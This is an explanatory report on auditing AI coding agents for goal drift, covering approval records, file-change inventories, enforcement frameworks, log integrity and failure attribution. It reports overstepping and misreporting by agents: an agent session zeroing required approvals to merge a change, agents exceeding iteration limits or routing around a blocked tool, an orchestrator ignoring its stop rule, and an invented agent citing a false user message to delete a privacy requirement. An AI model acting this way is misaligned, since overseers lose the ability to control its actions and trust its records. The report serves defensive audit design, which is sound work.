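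An "approved" entry in Agentic Redux means only that the change broke none of the rules. If nobody wrote a rule about price, the decision-maker could approve a €600 room. The claim that the log is complete rests on a mathematical proof about an idealised version of the system. According to the paper, a language model wrote about 90% of the appendix that contains the proofs. The paper's author checked the proofs, having caught errors in earlier versions, and warns that real software has bugs. An agent that found a way to act without going through the decision-maker would leave no entry in the log.

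### What an approver field has to show

An approver field can be filled in without identifying who made the decision. In 71 of 263 merges, the only approvals were ones an agent had submitted through Manji's account. The agent reviewed a colleague's change, then usually ran a script that approved it if every automated check had passed. In 57 of the 71 merges, markers showed that an agent had also helped write the change. GitHub's records for those 57 merges show one person proposing a change and another approving it, although agents had done much of the writing and reviewing.

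Manji examined the evidence for each step of a change. GitHub records identified the account that submitted an approval, and the transcripts identified the agent session, but neither showed who had decided to accept the change. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 merges had reached the live product.

The other 192 merges had approvals from engineers' accounts, but those don't prove that a person read the code either. One engineer has agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the review, then checks their findings and decides whether to post it, without necessarily reading every line. A team has to agree on what an approval means before an auditor can rely on one.

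For a goal record, the word "user" in the approver field is too little. The field should cover:

- the person who decided
- the account or agent session that submitted the decision
- the exact version the person approved
- any conditions they attached
- where to find the decision in their own words

Conditions attached to an approval are easy to lose. The same engineer approved two changes "with one precondition", but GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both changes went into the main code with the precondition unmet. If the hotel user replies "OK, if breakfast is included", the new text should read "under €430 in total, including breakfast". Otherwise the agent could book a room without breakfast and still cite the user's approval.

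The evidence also has to come from somewhere the agent can't write to. A button that works only with the user's login would qualify, as long as the agent doesn't have that login. Giving agents their own accounts helps but isn't enough on GitHub, where permission to propose a change also includes permission to review one. Manji suggests counting only approvals from a list of named people.

Agents must not be able to change the rule that the approver field is required. On 29 September, a script at Manji's company set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later. Every change to the approval settings that Manji found in the transcripts came from an agent session. An agent with the same power over a goal record could make the approver field optional just long enough to add an entry.

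Manji hadn't yet tried most of these measures when he wrote the paper. Three days after the study period ended, agents were still working through his account, and no auditor had assessed the evidence.

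## Checking changed files against the record

A revision entry can show that the user cut a website's idle limit from 30 minutes to 15, but not what the agent then did to the code. To find that out, an auditor compares the changed files with the record. A change that no task or requirement covers is an undeclared change.

The comparison needs a list of the files each task may change and an inventory of the folder before and after the work. A short script can make the comparison without a language model.

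### Linking tasks to files

Suppose the user asks for the shorter limit and for a help page that mentions it. The task list might look like this:

| Task | Requirement it serves | Files it may change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Change the idle limit | R1: sessions expire after 15 minutes of inactivity | `session.py`, `test_session.py` |
| 2. Update the help page | R2: the help page gives the current limit | `help.md` |

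If an executor in Abdo and Brom's workflow notices a problem outside the files in its task, it should write the problem down but not fix it. The user can then decide whether to add a task for it.

Before the executors start, the orchestrator lists the path, size and modification time of every file in the project's output folder. After each block of tasks, it makes a new list and looks for files that someone has created, changed or deleted. If C is the set of files that changed and P is the set that the tasks were allowed to change, then:

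undeclared changes = C − P

If anything is left over, the orchestrator should record it and stop, without trying to undo the change itself.

The opposite difference, P − C, is also worth checking. If the agent ticked off task 2 but didn't change `help.md`, it probably skipped the work.

### What to record about each file

Changing "30" to "15" doesn't alter a file's size, because both numbers have two digits. An inventory that recorded only sizes wouldn't show the change the user asked for. The next table adds modification times and hashes, which are fingerprints of a file's contents (shortened here to four characters). Each cell gives the value before and after the work.

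| File | Size in bytes | Modified | Hash | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `session.py` | 2,140 → 2,140 | 09:00 → 10:14 | a41f → 7c09 | Task 1 changed the limit |
| `help.md` | 880 → 931 | 09:00 → 10:31 | 52d0 → e6b8 | Task 2 added a sentence |
| `billing.py` | 5,310 → 5,310 | 09:00 → 10:15 | 3be2 → 3be2 | A program saved the file again without changing it |
| `settings.ini` | 412 → 412 | 09:00 → 09:00 | d81c → 90aa | A script changed one digit, then restored the old modification time |

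Comparing file sizes and modification times finds both requested changes, but it also wrongly flags `billing.py` as changed and misses the change to `settings.ini`. Comparing hashes gives the correct result for all four files.

Sizes and times are good enough for a quick check during the work, because few programs restore a modification time after an edit. Hashes are better evidence for an audit, but the script has to read every file to compute them. Hashing only the files whose size or time has changed is faster and avoids the false alarm, but it still misses `settings.ini`.

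A hash also can't show what changed inside a file. For that, the auditor needs a copy of the old version, which Git can supply if someone committed it.

### Cumulative checks and checks for each task

Abdo and Brom's orchestrator always compares the latest inventory with the one from the start of the round, and allows any file that a task has declared so far. They point out that this leaves a gap, because a later block can change a file that an earlier task declared. Suppose the agent raises the limit in `session.py` to 20 minutes while it is meant to be updating the help page:

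| Check after task 2 | Files that changed | Files allowed | Undeclared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | `session.py`, `test_session.py`, `help.md` | `session.py`, `test_session.py`, `help.md` | None |
| Task 2 only | `session.py`, `help.md` | `help.md` | `session.py` |

Checking each task separately requires one more inventory, made when task 1 ends. It can reveal a change that one task makes and a later task reverses, which a cumulative check at the end would miss.

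The script should use the inventory from the end of task 1 as the baseline for task 2. If it takes a new inventory just before task 2 begins, any change made between the tasks will already be in the baseline, and the comparison will miss it.

Separate checks are harder when several agents work at once, because an inventory doesn't show which agent changed a file. Giving each agent its own copy of the project solves this.

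### Whether the agent can ignore the check

Abdo and Brom's orchestrator runs the inventory, judges the result and writes the log entry. If it skips a check or excuses what it finds, the log may show no problem. The orchestrator recorded undeclared changes on 11 occasions but stopped on only four, although its instructions required it to stop every time.

Hartman (2026), in *Introducing Consort*, distinguishes three ways of making an agent follow rules. The last column applies them to the session-limit project.

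| Mode of enforcement | How it works | Hartman's example | In this project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Instructions that the model may ignore | superpowers, a set of written skills for coding agents | "Change only the files in your task" |
| Front-loaded structure | A strong specification and plan, followed by a largely trusted build | GitHub's Spec Kit | The task list with its permitted files |
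| Controls the agent cannot edit | Software that the agent has to work inside | Consort | A script, out of the agent's reach, that refuses to merge undeclared changes |

A project can use all three together. The script depends on the task list to determine which files to allow, so the list must also be kept where the agent can't edit it.

In Consort, Hartman's own framework, an ordinary program decides which step comes next, and a person has to approve each main decision. After a person approves the specification and its list of tests, Consort stores a hash of them and checks for changes until that stage of the work ends. An agent that can't pass a test therefore can't quietly rewrite the specification to match what it built. People can revise the plan between stages.

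There is little evidence for Consort so far. Hartman compares it with four other frameworks by their features, without running them on the same tasks. He has stated in advance his hypothesis that enforced controls lead to better code, but has not yet run the experiment.

Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering*, have some measurements. Their agents translated parts of a particle-physics program from Fortran to C++ in 14 runs, all from the same starting code. Eleven of the runs used a loop in which one agent wrote code and another reviewed it:

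- In eight, the researchers' own software, CodeScribe, capped the number of iterations (calls to the model) and rejected commands that weren't on its list.
- In three, Claude Code ran a similar loop, but the limits were only in the prompt.

When the limits were only in the prompt, the writing agent often exceeded them, once reaching 67 iterations against a limit of 30. No phase of a CodeScribe run exceeded its limit, since the software prevents it.

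The extra iterations don't seem to have helped much. With the same model, Opus 5, the three CodeScribe runs finished 12 to 15 files each, at $0.95 to $1.07 per file. The two Claude Code runs finished 13 and 15 files, at $1.88 and $1.18 per file. The two systems also differed in how they stored context and which commands they allowed, so the iteration limits may not explain the whole cost difference.

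These cases involved limits on effort and tools. They show that an agent can far exceed a numerical limit in its instructions, but not how often it would edit a file outside its task.

Enforcement also used up iterations, one for each rejected command, and agents running the cheaper Sonnet 5 model used much of their budget on retries. When CodeScribe blocked one agent from using a text-processing tool, the agent did the same job with a line of Python, which was permitted. That was harmless, but it shows that a list of permitted commands is a poor guide to which files will change, so an inventory is still useful.

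*MuninAI* (2026), which describes a self-hosted research assistant for groups, reports a smaller result of the same kind. Setting a limit of 30 tool calls in the code reduced the maximum number of calls per question from 43 to 31. Two earlier changes to the prompt had not helped, but one of them encouraged more thorough research, so it was a poor test of a written limit.

### Refusing a change in advance

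An inventory finds an undeclared change after the agent has made it. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) describes software that blocks the change beforehand. The software is meant for several coding agents working on the same project, where two changes that work separately can fail when combined.

Before an agent starts, it or a separate planner submits a declaration tied to an exact Git commit. The declaration lists changes the agent intends to make and others it might need, and can specify a region within a file. For the session limit, Claim Plane might respond like this:

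| Attempted change | In the declaration | What Claim Plane does |
|---|---|---|
| The limit in `session.py` | Intended | Allows it |
| The timeout in `settings.ini` | Possibly needed | Checks for conflicts with other agents, then issues a new version of the declaration and allows it |
| Anything in `billing.py` | Absent | Refuses it |

An auditor can match every accepted change to the version of the declaration that allowed it. But the declaration records what an agent or planner expected to do, which may go beyond what the user wanted. If the planner had listed `billing.py`, Claim Plane could have allowed the edit. So the team still has to link each declared change to a requirement that someone approved.

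Claim Plane can block only the changes that pass through its own file-handling software. If someone edits a file by another route, Claim Plane can detect that the file differs from the expected Git version and stop the work, unless Git ignores that file.

The first test covered only six pairs of features. A follow-up, also titled *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026), used 30 pairs and 360 runs. A run passed if both features worked and the combined program passed its checks.

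| Arrangement | Runs that passed | Runs in which agents had to take turns |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 23.3% | 0% |
| Claim Plane, with every declared change reserved at the start | 50.0% | 96.7% |
| Claim Plane, with only intended changes reserved at the start | 22.2% | 40.0% |
| Agents always take turns | 50.0% | 100% |

Reserving everything worked about as well as making the agents take turns, mostly because it had the same effect. The more flexible arrangement did badly because Claim Plane stopped 46 of its 90 runs when an agent attempted an undeclared change. In 45 of those 46 cases, the agent had declared the right file but tried to edit outside the declared region. In 15 cases, the edit was outside the region by ten lines or fewer.

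Nikolaev attributes the failures mainly to declarations that covered too little of each file and to the lack of a way to amend them during a run. He doesn't separate the blocked edits the task needed from those it didn't. Still, the result suggests that not every undeclared change should be treated as goal drift, since the person or model that wrote the declaration may have missed something. Permission for whole files is easier to get right than permission for line ranges, and an agent that needs another file should be able to request a recorded amendment.

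### From requirement to file to test

Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, focuses on linking each change to the reason for it. His software, Rel(AI)Build, stores a hash of the specification when someone approves it. It then keeps a file that links each acceptance criterion to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For the shorter idle limit, an entry would contain:

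- the criterion, "sessions expire after 15 minutes of inactivity"
- the implementing file, `session.py`
- the test file, `test_session.py`
- the status

When the agent works on a file, it has to run a command that links the file to a criterion. Later, the software uses Git to list the files that have changed since the current phase began, and flags any that aren't linked to a criterion. A team that copies this method should check that its Git command includes new files, because plain `git diff` leaves out files that nobody has added to Git.

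This check is weak because the agent makes the links. The check flags `billing.py` if the agent edits the file and fails to report it, but not if the agent links the file to the session criterion. Madatha acknowledges that this part of the system depends on the agent's cooperation and can detect an out-of-scope edit but not prevent it. Writing the list of permitted files before the work starts, as Abdo and Brom do, partly avoids this problem because the agent can't justify a file after editing it.

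To test Rel(AI)Build, Madatha planted 10 altered files, 15 agents with too many permissions and 20 forbidden commands or paths. It caught all of them. He stresses that these tests only confirm that each detector catches what he built it to catch. They did not cover the check for files without a criterion. In one real project, the most common gap Rel(AI)Build found was code with no registered test.

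### Blocking a merge when specification and code disagree

Some undeclared changes alter how parts of a program depend on each other. For example, an agent that is permitted to edit only `session.py` might make it use code from `billing.py`. A list of changed files would show nothing wrong, but a fault in billing could now log everyone out.

Grabowski (2026) proposes a way to check code against its specifications in *The Spec Growth Engine*. Each part of the system has a specification that lists what that part must provide to other parts, which parts it uses and which files belong to it. Software builds one map from the specifications and another from the links in the code, then compares them.

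| Mismatch | Result |
|---|---|
| A code file belongs to no specification | Blocks the merge |
| One part uses another without declaring it | Blocks the merge |
| One part uses another's internal files | Blocks the merge |
| A specification declares a link that the code doesn't use | Warning |
| A promised behaviour has no test | Warning |

The comparison works only for links that software can find by reading the code. If a program chooses its components while running, someone has to declare those links by hand.

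An agent could still make the maps agree by editing the specification. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) describes a working version of the engine, which compares each specification with the last accepted one to catch such edits. If an agent rewords a promise that another part relies on, the change stays pending until it is accepted, normally by a person. But if the other checks pass, the engine automatically accepts changes to acceptance criteria and to the list of files a part owns.

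That matters if the 15-minute limit appears only as an acceptance criterion. An agent could change it to 20 in the specification, the code and the test, and the engine would accept the new criterion without anyone's approval. The engine's report can show the old and new wording, so the user could still notice the change. A team that uses such a tool to detect goal drift should require approval for changes to acceptance criteria.

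The evidence beyond the design comes from one small number-guessing game. With a person guiding the work, the first version passed 43 tests and every blocking check. A language model then reviewed it against the written goal and found three gaps. The goal ruled out saving data between sessions and using the network, but no test checked for either, and the specification left out some promised behaviour. After two revisions, the reviewer found no more gaps. The same model had written the specifications, though, so it may have missed the same things in its review.

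Grabowski also gave the goal to agents in two other runs. One produced three components with 130 tests, and the other produced four components with 229 tests. The version a person guided had two components and 47 tests. All three versions passed the blocking checks, which test whether the specifications and code agree, but not whether the user wanted that much of either.

### What file checks miss

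**Effects outside the watched folder.** Abdo and Brom state that their check doesn't cover changes elsewhere on the computer. It also wouldn't show an email or a change to a live database. Dhruv and colleagues found a subtler case, in which Claude Code saved notes from one run in the user's private settings folder, and those notes led a later run to skip a whole directory of files. An inventory of the project would not have listed the notes. Watching more folders would catch more file changes, but for emails and databases an auditor needs the action log or the other system's own records.

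Opening a file doesn't change its contents, so an inventory can't show that an agent read a password. It also can't show a change that the agent made and undid between two inventories.

The inventory doesn't show unrequested changes inside a permitted file. Task 1 allows the agent to edit `session.py`. If the agent also removes a rule that logs users out when they change their password, the inventory looks the same as if it had changed only the limit. Someone has to read the differences line by line. This is easier when tasks are small and permit few files. A test for the old rule would also catch its removal if the agent couldn't edit the test.

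Other programs can change files while the agent works. Running Python code can create cache files, editors save backups, and sync software can alter files. To estimate how many such changes to expect, a team can take two inventories an hour apart with no agent running and compare them. It can then exclude the cache folders that appear, but it should keep the list of exclusions short and prevent the agent from editing it. If the agent could add `settings.ini` to the list, later checks would ignore every change to that file.

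## Auditing a finished run step by step

Checking which files changed can catch an agent that works outside its tasks, but not one that adds a task for itself and then keeps to it. To judge a finished run, an auditor also has to check where the requirements came from and follow the order in which things happened.

The audit has five steps:

1. Rebuild every version of the specification by starting from the baseline and applying the revision entries in order.
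2. Compare each version with the one before it and list the differences.
3. Look up the source that each entry cites, and check that it exists, comes from the person named and supports that exact change.
4. Match each action to the approved version in force when the agent took it.
5. Classify whatever doesn't match.

If the team also saved copies of the specification, the auditor should compare them with the rebuilt versions. If a saved copy contains a change that the rebuilt version lacks, someone edited the specification without making an entry.

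To check a source, the auditor should read the cited message and a few messages around it, because the user may have been answering a different question, as in Abdo and Brom's book project, or may have withdrawn the request soon after. The auditor should also read all the user's messages and note any request that no entry cites, to avoid blaming the agent for work the user wanted.

The auditor has to check the source of each revision before judging the agent's actions, because a revision that nobody with authority approved doesn't change the goal. This check produces two series of versions, one as recorded and one as approved, and the auditor judges the agent by the approved one.

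Matching actions to versions depends on accurate times. If the computer stamps files in local time and the transcript uses UTC, every file could seem to be an hour early or late. A file's modification time shows only its latest change, so the auditor needs the action log or Git history for any file the agent edited repeatedly.

The leftovers may include approved work that nobody entered, work that began before its approval, additions that nobody approved, changes with no entry, and files that other software produced. Where the evidence is missing, the auditor should classify the change as undecidable rather than guess.

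### A worked example

This run is invented. A user asks an agent to build a booking site for a village hall and approves six requirements at 09:00:

- R1: Visitors can see which days are free.
- R2: Visitors can request a booking.
- R3: A booking lasts at most four hours.
- R4: The caretaker gets an email about each request.
- R5: The site deletes visitors' contact details 30 days after their event.
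- R6: The site works on a phone.

The agent finishes at 13:00, and the record contains four revisions. The auditor looks up the source of each one in the transcript.

| Change in the record | Source and approver in the entry | What the transcript contains | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| R7 added: visitors can cancel a booking | Proposed by the agent; approved by the user at 10:20 | The agent's proposal at 09:58 and the user's reply at 10:20, "Yes, let people cancel" | Supported |
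| R3 changed from four hours to six | User's message, 11:02 | "Make it six hours, weddings run long" | Supported |
| R8 added at 11:40: a page of booking statistics | Agent; no approver | No request or approval | The agent's own addition |
| R5 deleted at 12:27 | User's message, 12:25 | No message at 12:25, and none about contact details | False source |

Before calling the last source false, the auditor checks that the transcript is complete and asks the user, who might have made the request by phone. In this example the transcript has no gaps, and the user never asked for the change.

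The auditor can now set out both series of versions:

| From | As recorded | As approved |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | R1–R6 | R1–R6 |
| 10:20 | R1–R7 | R1–R7 |
| 11:02 | R1–R7, with six hours in R3 | R1–R7, with six hours in R3 |
| 11:40 | R1–R8 | No change |
| 12:27 | R1–R4 and R6–R8 | No change |

Both series end with seven requirements, so counting them wouldn't reveal a problem.

Next, the auditor goes through the inventory of 40 changed files and compares the time and purpose of each change with the approved version in force at that time. A file that changed several times goes in the group for its most serious problem.

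| Group | Files | Share of all 40 | Share without build products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits an approved requirement in force at the time | 31 | 77.5% | 81.6% |
| Serves R7, but the agent wrote it before 10:20 | 2 | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| Serves R8 | 4 | 10.0% | 10.5% |
| Refactoring that no task or entry covers | 1 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Build products | 2 | 5.0% | Left out |

Build products are files that software generates from the code, such as a compressed copy of a style sheet. Their number depends on the tools, so the share of files that fit when build products are excluded, 31 of 38, is the better measure of the agent's conduct. If the same code had produced 200 more build products, the share of all files that fit would have dropped from 77.5% to 12.9% with no change in what the agent did.

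To confirm that the two files are build products, the auditor can rerun the build and compare its output with the files in the folder.

Neither share reflects the deletion of R5, because the agent never wrote the code to delete contact details and there is no changed file to count. The auditor finds the gap by working in the other direction, from each approved requirement to the files and tests that serve it, and R5 has none. This is arguably the worst problem in the run, since the hall would keep storing people's details after its owner had decided against it. An audit report should therefore list the problems as well as give a percentage.

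### Which evidence reveals which problem

Each of the four problems comes to light through a different kind of evidence.

| Problem | Evidence that reveals it | Why the other evidence isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody approved R8 | The goal record, where the approver field is empty | The inventory lists four files but not whether anyone wanted them |
| Nobody asked for R5 to go | The transcript | The entry looks like any other request from the user |
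| The agent refactored a file without a task | The file inventory | The goal record has no entry to check |
| The agent started R7 early | The times of the file changes and the approval | Both files serve a requirement that the user did approve |

The early work on R7 did no harm here, but if the user had refused at 10:20, the two files would have been unapproved work. Some actions taken before approval, such as sending an email, can't be reversed. An auditor can reasonably treat the early work on R7 as a lapse in procedure rather than goal drift.

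An auditor with only the final specification would notice the refactoring but miss the rest. The final version includes R7 and R8, so the early files and the statistics page both seem to fit, and 37 of the 38 files (97.4%) match it. It doesn't include R5, so R5's absence from the site looks correct.

Comparing the final version with the baseline is better because it shows that R7 and R8 were added, R3 changed and R5 was removed. It doesn't show who wanted each change or that two files came too early.

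A correct result can hide bad steps in the same way. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built HarnessAudit, a method for auditing an entire run using logs that the agents can't alter and snapshots of the environment before and after. They tested it on 210 tasks in areas such as finance, healthcare and office work, each with written rules about which tools and records the agents could use. Task completion was a poor indicator of whether agents had followed the rules, and violations accumulated as runs got longer. Real projects rarely have such thorough rules, so the auditor in the example has to reconstruct them from the approved versions.

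### Tracing an expansion to a reviewer's question

Extra work can also begin with a remark from another agent. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, describe a case in astropy, a software library for astronomers. They had added two agents to Claude Code: a reviewer that comments on the main agent's plan or code, and a critic that challenges those comments. The main agent makes its edits only after the other two agree.

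The task was to let users set a `header_rows` option when they write a table in RST, a plain-text format common in software documentation. Working alone, the main agent wrote a 24-line patch that passed the benchmark's hidden tests. With the reviewer and critic, it wrote a 32-line patch that also removed an existing setting and added a method for reading tables. This patch failed the tests.

Qiu and Gill used the log to find where the extra edits came from. During planning, the reviewer had asked, "what if the user calls read() separately?" The critic didn't reject the question as out of scope, and the main agent then wrote code to handle that case.

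An auditor following the five steps would find that the request mentions writing tables but not reading them. The auditor would also trace the new method to the reviewer, which had no authority to add requirements. A list of files would probably not have helped, because the extra edits were in the same part of the program as the requested ones.

The log is stronger evidence of where the idea came from than that the idea was bad. Someone who can write a table with extra header rows may well expect to read it back, and Qiu and Gill don't show which edits caused the tests to fail. The agents could have asked the user whether reading was part of the job.

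The reviewer and critic helped overall. The three agents together solved 75.2% of 500 real issues from open-source projects, compared with 71.6% for the main agent alone. They used about 4.5 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Qiu and Gill suggest that a later version could include a critic that checks scope.

### Actions that a log mentions but doesn't explain

The village hall audit relies on good evidence. In practice, a log may show that an agent did something without giving an auditor enough detail to work out what it did. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that contains a database call but not the query or the data returned.

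They measure the two properties separately. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and fidelity is the share of necessary details the log keeps for each one. Suppose the village hall log includes every file change, and an auditor needs five details about each: the time, the file, the agent, the old text and the new text. If the log keeps only the time and the file, coverage is 100% and fidelity is 40%. The auditor could still see that the agent started work on R7 too early, but couldn't tell the refactoring from a requested edit.

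Recoverable actions are one of five conditions that Nian and colleagues consider necessary for a sound audit. The deletion of R5 illustrates all of them. The auditor needs to know:

- what happened, which in this case is the full text of the deleted requirement
- the context, including anything the user and agent wrote shortly before
- whether the deletion broke a rule
- who was responsible, including any agent that told another to make the entry
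- whether the evidence is trustworthy

The other conditions are of little use without the last one. If the agent could edit the transcript, it could add the missing message from 12:25, and the false source would look genuine. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels. At the first and lowest, anyone can change an entry unnoticed. At the second, append-only storage stops people from deleting or reordering entries. At the third, hashes link the entries, so changing one breaks the links after it. At the fourth, digital signatures let an outsider verify the log without trusting the system that produced it.

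An auditor can reconstruct a run only from the evidence that survives, so details must be logged, and the log protected, while the agent is working. Nian and colleagues cite Aegis, a tool that checks each tool call before it runs and saves the full arguments, the output and the decision in a signed log. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is little compared with the seconds a model takes to respond.

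### Checking many runs with a ledger

A person can read one transcript closely, but a company may have thousands, and new questions come up after the runs are over. If one agent turns out to have edited billing files without permission, the company will want to know whether others did too. A model could reread every transcript to find out, but it would have to reread them all for the next question.

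In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) tested a way to avoid the repeated reading. A writer model goes through each transcript once and produces a ledger, a short factual account of the agent's actions and their results. The writer isn't given the rules that will be checked later, and it is instructed not to judge what the agent did. A reader model then checks each rule against the ledger alone and gives a verdict and a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

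The researchers used 900 transcripts, 300 from each of three benchmarks, which cover work such as managing email, booking travel and helping customers. Scripts worked out the correct answers from the tool results. In the main tests, a fairly small model, with 12 billion parameters, was both the writer and the reader. The researchers compared this setup with having the same model or a 31-billion-parameter model reread the transcripts.

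The results use AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen transcript that breaks a rule than to a randomly chosen one that doesn't. A tie counts as half. A model that guesses would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.

The ledger was most impressive on four rules that combine several facts, which the researchers tested on 300 of the transcripts:

| Method | AUC on rules that combine facts |
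|---|---|
| Small model reading the ledger | 0.777 |
| Large model rereading the transcript | 0.713 |
| Small model rereading the transcript | 0.706 |

Most of the lead came from one rule, which forbids emails to anyone the user didn't mention. The large model did better than the ledger by 0.041 on rules about single actions in the same transcripts, and by 0.080 on rules from another benchmark that required adding up amounts. The ledger was significantly better than the small model on four of eight sets of rules, and the two did not differ significantly on the rest.

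How many tokens a ledger saves depends on how many rules a team checks. For the 300 longest transcripts, writing a ledger took about 32,000 tokens and each check of it took about 2,100, while rereading the transcript took about 30,000 tokens per check. A single check therefore uses slightly more tokens with a ledger, but two checks use fewer, and eight use 45,000–50,000 instead of 240,000. If a team knows all its rules in advance and can check them in a single reading, the advantage may disappear. In a test with ten rules, checking them all in one rereading was about as accurate as using a ledger and took about as many tokens.

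A plain chronological account worked better than a form with seven fixed sections. The researchers looked at 611 actions that involved a recipient, an amount or a file, and the plain account kept that detail next to the action 71% of the time, compared with 30% for the form. One form merged ten purchases into a single line and left out the amount.

The ledgers failed in three situations:

- When the evidence was in long files or command outputs, the ledger's AUC was 0.770, against 0.896 for the same model rereading the transcript.
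- On two rules that depended on the content of messages, such as whether the user had requested a payment, the ledger was behind by 0.127.
- In one benchmark, both the user and the agent could use tools, and the ledgers often left out which of them had acted. The reader then blamed agents for things that users had done.

The last two are serious for an audit of goal changes, because checking a source means finding out who asked for what. A ledger might help an auditor find every run in which an agent touched the billing files. But the auditor should read the user's messages in the transcript to find out whether the user asked to remove R5. A better ledger for this purpose would copy those messages word for word.

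A script can do some of this work without a model. In one benchmark, when the log included the full details of each tool call, a program that listed them was more accurate than the ledger on rules about single actions, with an AUC of 0.963 against 0.938. On rules that combined facts, the program was no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.496.

Nagarajan and colleagues advise organisations to keep the original transcripts, because anything missing from a ledger is missing from every later check. They didn't test agents that try to mislead the writer.

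### Asking a model to find the faulty step

When a run has failed and the goal record is poor, an auditor might ask a model to read the transcript and find where the run went wrong, a task researchers call automated failure attribution. The model has to name the agent responsible and the decisive error step. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines that step as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

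Models found it very hard to identify which agent and which step caused a failure when researchers first set them the task. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failures from 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset called Who&When. Their best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

Current models do much better with no special method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several this way in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. Anthropic's Opus 5 found the right agent in 66.7% of the short runs in Who&When and 82.1% of the long ones. It found the right step in 50.8% of the short runs but only 35.7% of the long ones, which have many more steps to choose from.

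Specialised methods improve accuracy a little. Deng and colleagues have a model map how each step used the results of earlier ones, then trace the error back to its origin. Across all 184 runs in Who&When, this identified the right agent in 72.3% and the right step in 52.7%, the best results found so far. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) shows the model mainly the steps that contributed to the final result. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, its accuracy was 69.6% for the agent and 46.2% for the step.

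Accuracy varies enormously with the kind of run:

| Failed runs | Best exact-step accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro: 6,257 runs, each with a planted error | 90.9% | Duan and colleagues |
| Who&When: 184 runs | 52.7% | Deng and colleagues |
| TraceElephant: 218 runs with natural errors | 27.1% | Duan and colleagues |
| LongRCA: 1,140 runs, averaging 156 steps | 23.6% | Luo and colleagues |

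In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) produced both the highest figure and one of the lowest with the same method, a small program trained on labelled examples to identify faulty steps. The planted errors probably explain much of the difference. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro consists of originally successful runs that failed after one error was inserted into each. Duan and colleagues' program still found 86.8% of the faulty steps after they removed the task descriptions and masked the words that carry the content. This suggests that the program relies partly on the form of a planted error and may not need the content of the mistake.

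The LongRCA result is probably a better guide to long runs. Even when Luo and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the correct step, accuracy rose only to 36.2%. Their Who&When tests were also easier in one respect, because the model saw the correct answer to the task, which an auditor of a real run often won't have.

Failure attribution also differs from auditing the goal, because it means finding the mistake that made a task fail, and a goal can drift even in a run that succeeds. The village hall site works, and its statistics page may be excellent, so there is no failure for a model to trace. If a run does fail, the agent that made the decisive mistake may have been faithfully following a requirement that another agent invented.

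These tools are more useful for deciding where to start reading. On 126 natural failures from Who&When, Duan and colleagues' program ranked the faulty step first in only 37.5% of cases, but among the top three in 77.8%. An auditor could read those three steps first, look up the requirement each one served, and check who had asked for it.

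## What audits of real projects have found

Auditors of real projects rarely have a complete transcript and a user who can still answer questions, as the auditor in the village hall example did. Abdo and Brom examined the logs of all their work with their own workflow between 11 September and the end of October 2026. The agents that carried out single tasks mostly kept to their permitted files. The agent in charge of the checks was less reliable and often continued when the rules required it to stop.

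### The workflow and its stop rule

The work passes through six stages, and the agent can begin one only when the user asks for it.

| Stage | What the agent produces |
|---|---|
| Decision | A record of one decision, the alternatives the user rejected, and what would prompt a rethink |
| Specification | What the work must do, with a source for every technical claim |
| Plan | The files involved, likely side effects, and steps that each have a way to verify them |
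| Tasks | Small tasks in blocks, each task with the files it may change |
| Execution | The work itself and a log |
| Archive | Lessons for the project's memory, which the user can accept or refuse |

The user must approve each of the first four documents in words before the agent can continue. A reviewing agent with read-only access to files also checks each document for the defects on a fixed list for that stage.

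The orchestrator runs its inventory comparison, called the block check, after each block of tasks. If it finds an undeclared change, the stop rule requires it to log the change and end the round (one continuous stretch of execution).

All but one of these controls are what Hartman calls persuasion, because the model that has to follow the rules also applies them. The exception is the reviewer's read-only access, which Claude Code enforces.

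The study covers nine pieces of work, which Abdo and Brom call features, in seven projects. Four of the features produced software, such as a numerical solver and a video-analysis program. The other five produced books, a research dossier or a research paper, and one of these five produced the paper that reports the study.

The agents finished 288 of the 581 tasks planned across the features. Nearly all the unfinished tasks were in two book revisions, where the agents finished 63 of 354. They finished 225 of 227 in the other seven features. The logs contain 247 block checks.

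### What the checks flagged

The orchestrator marked 11 of the 247 checks (4.5%) as containing undeclared changes.

| Where the change came from | Checks | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| A file-sync program | 6 | The orchestrator stopped the round in three cases. In two others, the round ended because a task had failed its own test. In the last, the orchestrator deleted the files without asking, and the round then paused |
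| The orchestrator, acting on a request or authorisation given mid-round | 3 | It carried on each time |
| A command that verified a task | 1 | The orchestrator noted a reason and carried on |
| An executor | 1 | The orchestrator stopped, and the users approved deleting the leftover files |

The sync program caused more than half of the alarms. It left temporary files in one project. In another, it set back the modification times of two scripts and replaced a build product with an older version. After the first alarm in the second project, Abdo and Brom told the orchestrator to resume without asking at each step, and that instruction still applied when the next alarm came. False alarms can weaken a control because users get tired of answering them.

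None of the 11 is a clear case of goal drift. The closest is the executor's unrequested syntax check.

The study's clearest example of expansion that nobody asked for isn't among the 11. The orchestrator misread a reply about a book's figures and added four tasks. The check didn't flag the new figures because they belonged to listed tasks. It did flag the work of undoing this mistake, which the users, Abdo and Brom, later ordered, because no task covered that work.

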